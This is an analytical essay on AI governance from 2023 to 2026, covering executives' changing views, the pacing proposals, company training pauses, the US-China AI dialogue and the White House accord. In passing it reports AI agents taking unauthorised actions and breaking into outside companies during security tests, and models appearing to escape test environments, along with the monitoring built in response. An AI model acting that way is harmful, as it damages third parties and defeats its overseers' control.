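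Five of the seven authors became more favourable between their two texts, and four of those five also became less balanced. Pichai argued for regulation in a cautious 2020 article, but in 2025, writing about the Paris summit, he warned against rules that held back innovation. Altman changed markedly within 2024. The most extreme texts in both directions date from late 2023 onwards, so Pérez-Urbina describes polarisation as well as a general shift. Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety policy were the most critical, and Suleyman became more critical over time. Every author who acknowledged a risk went on to justify or resolve it, often with more technology.

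Pérez-Urbina attributes the change to impressive new models, commercial rivalry and competition with China, and suggests that some executives were also reacting against the talk of safety in 2023. Eighteen of the 19 executives and investors he first considered had not signed the letter calling for a pause.

The study is better evidence for the variety of views than for the effect of ChatGPT. Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before the launch and one from after. Both of Taneja's texts came before it, and all of the other four authors' texts came after. Pérez-Urbina himself cautions that people write differently for different audiences, which matters when each author has only two texts. An article about an innovation summit would probably be more cheerful than one about regulation, whatever year it was written.

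### Did safety diplomacy end?

Pérez-Urbina sees the Paris summit as the point when global consensus turned from safety to action and faster innovation. The AI Now Institute describes a "total reversal" in American federal policy and a growing reluctance to regulate in Europe. Statements by heads of government and the loss of Biden's reporting rule strongly support this view.

Two months before the Paris summit, Leicht (2024) argued instead, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, that advocates of AI safety had asked for too much during the policy window that ChatGPT opened. They wanted binding rules against dangers that had mostly not appeared yet, so the costs came immediately and the benefits later. Their warnings about AI-assisted biological weapons gave some politicians an exaggerated sense of urgency, which hurt the advocates' credibility when early evidence was less alarming.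 The advocates also provoked organised opposition, as in California, where an ambitious safety bill failed in 2024. In his view, the safety institutes were the main success because they built expertise without imposing costs on anyone.

Events in 2025 fit Leicht's argument fairly well. Trump revoked the order but kept the institute, and Britain's institute survived a change of government and a new name. But Leicht acknowledges a weakness in his advice, which assumes that dangers will grow gradually, with warnings that open new policy windows. If a model became very dangerous without such warnings, institutes that can test models but not stop their release would not be enough.

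The institutes' international network also continued its work. In July 2025 its members tested how well AI agents resisted fraud and leaks of sensitive information in several languages. That December they dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as co-ordinator and the United States still a member. A second edition of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report appeared in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit.

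Much of the disagreement is about what safety diplomacy was meant to achieve. Friendly governments were better able to test models and compare their methods in early 2026 than at the time of Bletchley, when no institute had yet tested a model before release. But diplomacy had done very little to restrain the race between the United States and China. China was still outside the network, and the two governments had held no official talks on AI since Geneva in May 2024.

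## Developers ask for limits and governments reopen talks, 2026

In the spring of 2023, scientists and campaigners asked for a pause in AI training, but the leading companies continued. Three years later, executives and researchers at those companies wanted a way to slow down, though the American president saw little need for one.

Anthropic began the exchange in June 2026 with a report on AI that helps build its own successors, which developers call recursive self-improvement. If each model speeds up work on the next, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow down, but it did not offer to stop alone. It said a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. Downes (2026) quotes the passage in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,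 a commentary on a later essay by Dario Amodei.

Amodei doubted that politics could keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay from the same month, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

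OpenAI replied that governments should decide the pace. Sundar Pichai had said much the same about the pause letter in 2023. The reply committed OpenAI to very little, because the US government, which had the most power over the company, had published a plan for winning the AI race.

### The employees' statement

Reports in July revealed that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during security tests, including break-ins at outside companies. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said on a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for what the models could do.

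On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

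This was a smaller request than the 2023 pause letter's demand that training stop at once, and it came from people with far more influence over the companies. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now had his own company. Willison (2026) put the total number of signatories at 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

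Most employees at the main laboratories did not sign the letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,095 signatories from these laboratories, roughly 4% of the 26,000 or so employees listed on LinkedIn. At Google and DeepMind, the share was 1.9%. LinkedIn is a rough guide to staff numbers, and people who did not sign may have agreed with the letter or may never have been asked to sign. Mowshowitz noted that senior staff were much more likely to have signed.

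### The first pauses

OpenAI had by then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to an 18 August report, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The pause covered some of its training and lasted two weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If they cannot resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the model.

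Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had built a system that ends a task when a model appears to be escaping its test environment, and had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Both companies asked the testing group METR to review what had happened.

Nolan saw the companies competing over which took safety more seriously, while each tried not to slow down so much that it lost customers to a rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Both pauses lacked this, because each company chose when to stop and restart, and its rivals could not check.

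Altman addressed the problem of rivals at a company meeting shortly after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that he discussed a voluntary safety pause that OpenAI might co-ordinate with other laboratories. Siddiqui added that OpenAI was short of computing power. So many people were using Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing, since it can use the same computers to serve customers.

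### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his own proposal in mid-September and gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. He also feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in OpenAI's incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

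He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so the extra time would have taught researchers little. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models had faults worth studying, and he believed another year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

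This is a reasonable argument about technical research, but it leaves out other uses of a pause. Governments in 2023 had no institutes able to test a model and no system for checking what companies were training. Six months might have helped them build both, even if researchers could have learned little from the models of the time.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to co-ordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

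The second step would need government support, because some forms of co-ordination are "legally challenging". Amodei probably meant competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Companies that wanted a joint slowdown therefore had a practical reason to turn to Washington, apart from any wish to be regulated.

Altman backed pacing within days. He said that shifting their focus to safety would have drawbacks for developers but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter, also responded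 favourably.

ABC News described Altman's announcement as dialling back OpenAI's development of AI. That change is harder to measure than the company's August pause, because a shift in emphasis has no start and end dates that an outsider could check.

### Trump, the Security Council and Xi

President Trump at first played down the need to slow progress, telling reporters in Ireland in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The companies had often made the same argument. In the essay that called for pacing, Amodei also warned that Chinese developers might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk.

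The United States and China still favoured different forums for discussing AI. Altman and Demis Hassabis had joined Trump at a meeting of the G7, which does not include China. China wanted a larger role for the United Nations, but the American delegation in Delhi had rejected global governance of AI altogether.

On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Hugging Face was one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Anthropic had sent Clark, rather than its chief executive, to the council's first meeting on AI in 2023. Adopting rules would be harder for the council than holding a briefing, because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

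Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a three-day state visit on the day of the briefing. He said at the summit that people should ensure AI was "always under human control". Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended the state dinner. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents.

The United States and China each announced the agreement in their own words. The White House issued a fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, published *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

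| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it said both sides had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | An exchange of views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

The two versions agree on the substance and differ most on the name, which mattered to Trump, who was pressing his own government to adopt it. Xinhua did not use the new term or report that China had accepted it. If the governments could not use the same name for their subject, they would probably find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

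The idea for the channel came from government as well as the companies. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called for secure lines of communication between governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had already been working on a channel with Chinese officials the weekend before.

The September announcements show that both governments planned a round of talks in November, but not who would attend or what would count as progress. On 30 November Amodei praised the White House for setting up the hotline and encouraging further co-operation, both achievements from September.

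Even so, the agreement went beyond the Geneva talks of May 2024, which had ended without a joint statement or a second meeting. An incident channel is also useful to rivals who intend to keep competing, because neither side has to slow down to use it. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese network, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

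### A one-page accord

Four days after the summit, on 29 September, Trump gathered industry leaders at the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then owned by Musk's SpaceX). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

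The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it is voluntary. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", but Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

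Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, but he now used the same method Biden had used before issuing it, having companies sign a set of promises announced at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both sets.

The 2023 promises had no deadlines, but Trump's officials later added some to the accord. On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas they could not check many of the earlier promises. But auditors need standards to audit against, and the companies must hire them a month before the standards are due.

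The accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models. On the day of the signing, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and announced products, including a personal assistant, that would make AI more capable and independent.

### What the companies slowed, and what they released

OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release models through the autumn. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the second week of September and followed it in November with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the research group Epoch AI reported that the model had set a record on an index combining many tests of ability. About a week later, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever.

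On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law and set out further steps by Anthropic. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pace frontier development more generally. He still considered a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

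Anthropic had put off the first and largest stage of its next model's training, pretraining, until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). More than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", as quoted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The table lists the steps whose length the companies made public.

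| Company | What it slowed | How long | Occasion or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training | Two weeks | After the July incidents, while it moved resources to safety |
| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | After the July incidents |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | To deal with safety and security concerns |
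| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | First 14 days after training | An experiment; applies only to models that advance the frontier |

All four steps concern training or internal research, and none kept a finished model from customers. If a company stops training in August, the effect may not appear in its releases until the following year, so the autumn's releases do not prove that the pauses had no effect. To outsiders, however, the race did not yet look any slower.

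The 14-day wait attracted the most criticism. Parekh, in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop.

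Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would become critical only after six more generations of Claude. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would then add up to 12 weeks. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

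Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the proposals a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also wants to co-ordinate with China, but he expects more from a slowdown at home. He would also keep the export controls on chips and supports three bills aimed at restraining China, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

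### Alarm, influence or a protected lead

Fear is the simplest explanation for the companies' appeals. Altman, whom Axios described as a leading proponent of faster AI, changed his language within days of the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training though no law required it. In April, before the incidents became public, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security. One of its researchers resigned in September over what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher who stayed estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Employees at his level had little to gain commercially from such an estimate.

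The New York Times, however, reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the incidents. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. David Karpf, a critic who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's offering.

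Anthropic's draft prospectus for that offering warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of alarm than it sounds, because companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

A wish to shape regulation would explain other features of the appeals. Amodei asked governments to require competitors to match a step that Anthropic had already taken. That requirement would place little burden on Anthropic and more on its rivals. Karpf argues that Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors fails because only the supervisors can count on severe government penalties. The White House Accord gave the industry public credit for responsibility without a legal duty, which is what a company trying to avoid regulation would want.

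But Amodei then asked for more than the accord. He wants a federal law that sets minimum rules and lets states go further, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company trying to escape strict rules would normally want the opposite, and OpenAI had asked in 2025 for protection from state laws. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with Amodei on both points. Amodei's positions count against the idea that Anthropic wanted only a show of regulation, though it may still have wanted rules that it was better prepared to meet than other companies were.

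Karpf also points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow it. A leading company has an obvious interest in keeping everyone in their current position. Amodei wrote that co-ordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". He presented this as a merit of the plan, but it is close to what his critics accuse him of wanting. That summer Anthropic had also stayed off a list of companies supporting open-weight models. It said it had never advocated a ban on them, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers.

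A speed limit would be a poor way to protect a lead, however, because the 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. The company in front has to wait, and those behind it can catch up. Altman and Musk had good reasons to support slowing Anthropic even if neither was worried about safety. Only rules that also held back followers, such as export controls or limits on distillation, would clearly favour the leader.

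Anthropic's shares rose by about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on news of its latest delay, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as much of a sacrifice. Because shareholders gained, the delay was not a costly signal that morning. But one morning's trading in a newly listed, volatile stock is thin evidence, and investors may have thought that caution would help the company in the long run.

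Alarm best explains the timing of the companies' appeals, which grew much stronger after July, but their interests better explain how little each was prepared to give up alone. Both can be true, since an executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still refuse to let a competitor benefit from his caution.

### The fourth anniversary

Amodei published his second essay four years to the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails that day in a statement from Altman, which Mowshowitz discussed under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Altman had declared his "code red" over Google almost exactly a year earlier.

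## Why firms raced and governments talked

In 2023, companies hurried AI products to market while politicians met to discuss the dangers. By the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, these roles seemed less simple, because Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic was among the leaders of the race, was asking governments to limit its speed. There are at least five competing explanations for why companies and governments behaved differently. One can test them by comparing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with each other, doing the same for Britain, the United States, China and France, and looking at how all of them behaved in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

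### Different stakes

When ChatGPT launched, companies may have seen a market they could lose, and politicians a product that might harm voters, who would blame them for doing nothing. Google's alarm fits this explanation well, and so does the Senate hearing of May 2023, where several members regretted having acted too late on social media.

Fear of blame explains President Biden's agenda better than Rishi Sunak's. Politicians who feared blame would have begun with the harms voters were already noticing, such as cheating and fraud. The G7 leaders roughly did so, and Biden's executive order covered discrimination and workers' rights. But Sunak left such harms to other forums and built his summit around dangers that no voter had experienced. Just before the summit opened, the technology site ITPro Today reported that the event had highlighted diverging priorities in London and Washington.

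The market that ChatGPT revealed also cannot explain the timing of its release. OpenAI rushed it out before anyone knew that market existed, apparently because of a rumour about a rival.

France proposed duties for general-purpose systems before it had Mistral to protect, and opposed stricter ones afterwards. This suggests that a government with a promising company sees much the same stakes as the company does. The important difference may therefore be between those with a product at risk and those without one, rather than between firms and governments.

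### Different costs

The Bletchley declaration required no new law and did not restrict any company, whereas a company that held back its chatbot in early 2023 risked losing customers. If governments and companies acted mainly on what they would have to give up, we would expect governments to have signed general texts readily but hesitated over any real duty, and companies to have promised mostly what they already did.

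Shortly before the 2023 summit, Sunak gave a speech, which Ritchie and colleagues quote, saying that the public should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". He added that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The summit's declaration placed no duty on Chinese developers, so China could also endorse it easily.

However, some government actions involved spending, political risk or burdens on companies. The £100 million that Britain put into its institute was a sunk cost in CSET's sense. Sunak also risked embarrassment if leaders stayed away from the summit. Six days beforehand, Vice President Kamala Harris had only just confirmed that she would attend and Ursula von der Leyen had not yet confirmed, according to the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank. Biden's reporting rule bound companies by law, and his chip controls cost American exporters sales.

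Anthropic's conduct in 2022 is another exception, because it kept Claude from the public to its own disadvantage. The oddest case is the 2025 Paris summit, where the United States refused to sign a non-binding declaration. Perhaps signing had become politically damaging at home, where the new administration presented regulation as an obstacle to winning. That is plausible, but this explanation can fit any decision if we are free to add political damage after the event.

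A government can organise a summit in months but needs years to pass a major law, so part of the contrast in 2023 may reflect which tools governments could use first. Many of their large investment plans came in 2025, after talk of safety had faded. But not all competitive policy was slow, since the chip controls were ready before ChatGPT appeared.

### The American lead

One explanation is that in 2023 the United States could discuss limits on AI without much fear that China would overtake it. If so, Washington should have lost interest in limits as its lead shrank, and that seems to be what happened in early 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January and stocks fell sharply. In February, JD Vance spoke in Paris about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

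Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before Nvidia's shares collapsed. The administration then used the model to justify a decision it had already made. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order, according to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Some theory supports the idea that a wide lead calms a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states over risky technology, and the outcome depends largely on how hostile the rivals are and how far apart they are in capability. If the state that is behind is not very capable, or hostility is only moderate, it waits to use the technology until it has learned to make it safe, unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the gap is small, it risks cutting corners on safety. By this logic, talks should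 have been easier in 2023 than after R1. Yet China kept its pre-release registration system after R1, although officials used it mainly to control political content.

Talks between Washington and Beijing resumed in September 2026. That month Trump said America was "leading China, and all others", a remark quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The American government may have felt able to talk because it was confident of its lead, but the break-ins by American AI agents that summer are a more direct reason.

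The explanation is more convincing for the summit hosts. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's influence over the industry, the European Union's power over markets and China's economic weight, but it could still invite people to a summit. Sunak wanted the country to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". South Korea, France and India, which held the later summits, also had more to gain from hosting than the two leading powers did.

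Britain's gain was modest. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the results to be near the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier. He also thought that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to leadership, and that its influence might already have peaked. Many middle powers could have sought this role in 2023, so the American lead does not explain why Britain did.

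### People with a proposal ready

Sunak had found a role for himself in AI safety by early June 2023, though accounts differ on whose idea it was. Ritchie and colleagues write that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in Downing Street that Britain could lead a summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who recalled that Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself. In TIME's account, he invited them to a summit that his government was already planning.

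TIME's sources also recalled Sunak asking why the executives had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published that statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about it in advance, or the sources may have combined two conversations. Their account therefore doesn't reliably show who had the idea first, though in both versions a small group of people knew of the idea before the public did.

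Several of the people who prepared the talks already had ties to AI companies and safety research. Paul Christiano was part of the British taskforce. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that he was both an OpenAI employee and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, when the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. His research centre was also one of the government's partners for the summit. Matt Clifford also helped to prepare the summit. Clarke (2025), in *Matt Clifford*, describes the American investor Reid Hoffman offering to show him "something cool" after a board meeting in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

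These ties have lasted. In *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, considered Sunak's paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* reports that Clifford has since joined the same company. These later jobs show how few people moved between the companies and the talks, though they do not reveal what either man wanted in 2023.

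If individuals were decisive, policy should have changed when they left. It did in Washington in January 2025, but it changed much less in London, where the Labour government kept Sunak's institute. In 2026 Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, signed up six companies to a safety accord and agreed to a dialogue with China, so the same person can produce opposite policies when events change.

Google is another counterexample. The engineers behind LaMDA could not persuade executives to release it, and the company acted only after ChatGPT succeeded. Even advocates with a ready proposal need an event to prompt a decision. It is also easy to credit advocates in hindsight, because every decision has some advocate behind it.

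The safety network may have helped start both the corporate race and the government talks. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that activists who fear AI have only accelerated it. Anthropic's history partly supports this. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's progress founded the company, and a rumour about its chatbot seems to have hastened ChatGPT's release. But "only" is too strong, because Google had its own chatbot and Microsoft had been preparing one.

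### A false contrast?

Perhaps firms and governments did not behave so differently. The United States tightened its chip controls two weeks before Bletchley, and Britain originally founded its taskforce to strengthen domestic industry. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei competed with each other while encouraging the talks. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and argues that neither is regulated in any meaningful sense.

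The Biden administration was competing in AI throughout its safety diplomacy. According to Transformer, senior officials became more concerned after ChatGPT's release that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's high command came back to China.

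Companies' support for regulation also had limits. The AI Now Institute notes that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. Unlike a general endorsement of regulation, a specific rule might bind his company.

Even allowing for all this, governments and companies acted differently. In 2023 governments began to set up bodies to test AI models and compare methods, while no leading company agreed with its rivals to delay a model. When companies did pause some training in 2026, each chose its own dates.

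### How the explanations compare

In the table below, "fits" means the explanation would lead one to expect the observation, and "fails" means it would lead one to expect something else. "Open" means the explanation does not cover the case or the evidence is inconclusive.

| Observation | Stakes | Costs | American lead | People and proposals | False contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms:** OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out before anyone knew the demand | Fails | Fits | Open | Fits | Open |
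| **Firms:** Google released a chatbot after years of refusing | Fits | Fits | Open | Fails | Open |
| **Firms:** Anthropic kept Claude back in 2022 | Open | Fails | Open | Fits | Fits |
| **States:** Britain held a safety summit but passed no law on frontier AI | Fails | Fits | Fits | Fits | Open |
| **States:** The United States tightened chip controls and required safety reports in the same month | Open | Fails | Fits | Open | Fits |
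| **States:** China endorsed the Bletchley declaration while trying to catch up | Open | Fits | Open | Open | Fits |
| **States:** France proposed duties in 2022 and opposed stricter ones in 2023 | Fits | Fits | Open | Fits | Fits |
| **2023:** Governments built testing bodies while no leading company paused | Fits | Fits | Open | Open | Fails |
| **2025:** The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration | Open | Fails | Open | Fits | Fits |
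| **2026:** Companies asked for limits and Washington reopened talks with Beijing | Fits | Open | Open | Fails | Fits |

Counting the entries each explanation fits would be misleading. The idea that the contrast is false fits often because it predicts a mixture, and most of the record is mixed. The explanation based on the American lead fits every case it applies to, but it applies to few.

Costs explain why governments agreed to far more than they would enforce, which is the most important feature of the talks. They do not explain why Britain acted first or why its summit was about extreme risks. Sunak and the people around him explain both. What firms had at stake best explains which of them moved fastest once ChatGPT had succeeded. The American lead probably made talks easier for Washington without causing them.

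China was absent from the institutes' network partly because its members had decided not to include Chinese institutions, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that Beijing was unwilling to take part.

### If OpenAI had waited

If Altman had ignored the rumour about Anthropic in November 2022 and his staff had kept preparing GPT-4 for March instead of releasing ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot could have been the first that millions of people tried. Microsoft was already working on the new Bing and launched it five weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4.

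Their first impression would then have been of a large company's product that insulted and threatened some of its users. Google would still have had reason to panic, since the challenge would have come from a rival search engine. But Microsoft might have waited longer if ChatGPT had not shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes. Either way, the commercial race would probably have started by the spring of 2023.

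ChatGPT's effect on governments depends on whether they were reacting to its release or to GPT-4. The pause letter came two weeks after GPT-4 and called for a pause in training more powerful models. If governments were reacting to GPT-4, the warnings and the summit could have come at about the same time without ChatGPT. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes the G7's code of conduct and the Bletchley declaration as a direct response to advances in general-purpose and generative AI, and GPT-4 was one of these advances.

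But politicians may first have needed some months for themselves and their voters to get used to a chatbot. In that case the whole sequence would have happened later. ChatGPT came out 104 days before GPT-4, so the table adds 104 days to each date.

| Event | Actual date | Date after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak announces the summit | 7 June 2023 | 19 September 2023 |
| Bletchley summit opens | 1 November 2023 | 13 February 2024 |
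| Seoul summit opens | 21 May 2024 | 2 September 2024 |
| Institutes' network first meets | 20 November 2024 | 4 March 2025 |

Sunak would still have been prime minister for the first summit, but not for the second. The network would have first met six weeks after Trump took office, if it had met at all. A delay that hardly mattered in 2023 could have mattered a good deal by 2025, because the American institute would have had fewer results and partners to show the new administration as it decided what to do with the institute. This calculation is crude because officials who saw an election coming might have hurried.

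Much would have happened regardless of when ChatGPT was released, because the American chip controls, China's first rules on AI-generated content, the European Union's work on general-purpose systems and the growth in computing power for training had all begun before then.

Timing had more effect on the order in which companies released their chatbots and on the impression of rapid progress. That impression probably made the scientists' warnings more believable.

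The form of the talks depended most on particular people. Another prime minister might have left the subject to the G7, whose leaders had begun their own process before Sunak announced anything. The testing institutes would have been less likely without him, at least in 2023, because Britain put far more money into its institute than the United States did and had turned its taskforce towards safety months earlier.

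### Did generative AI make large companies more powerful?

The race and the talks may also have both increased the power of the largest technology companies. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, argue that ChatGPT and the rapid spread of generative AI acted as a focusing event that concentrated power in these companies. They add a technology stream, which the companies dominate, to John Kingdon's three policy streams of problems, proposals and politics. This dominance lets the companies influence all the streams at once, mainly in their own interest.

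*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, a later paper by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), calls such companies "super policy entrepreneurs". Unlike Kingdon's ordinary policy entrepreneur, a super policy entrepreneur works in every stream, at every stage of policymaking and in many fields. In an August 2026 interview with NUS, his university in Singapore, Araz Taeihagh said that oil and drug companies concentrate on policy for their own industries, whereas technology companies affect how governments see problems in general and which solutions look practical. He and his co-authors had expected more clashes between companies and governments, but they found what he called "symbiosis", because officials wanted to use the companies' tools.

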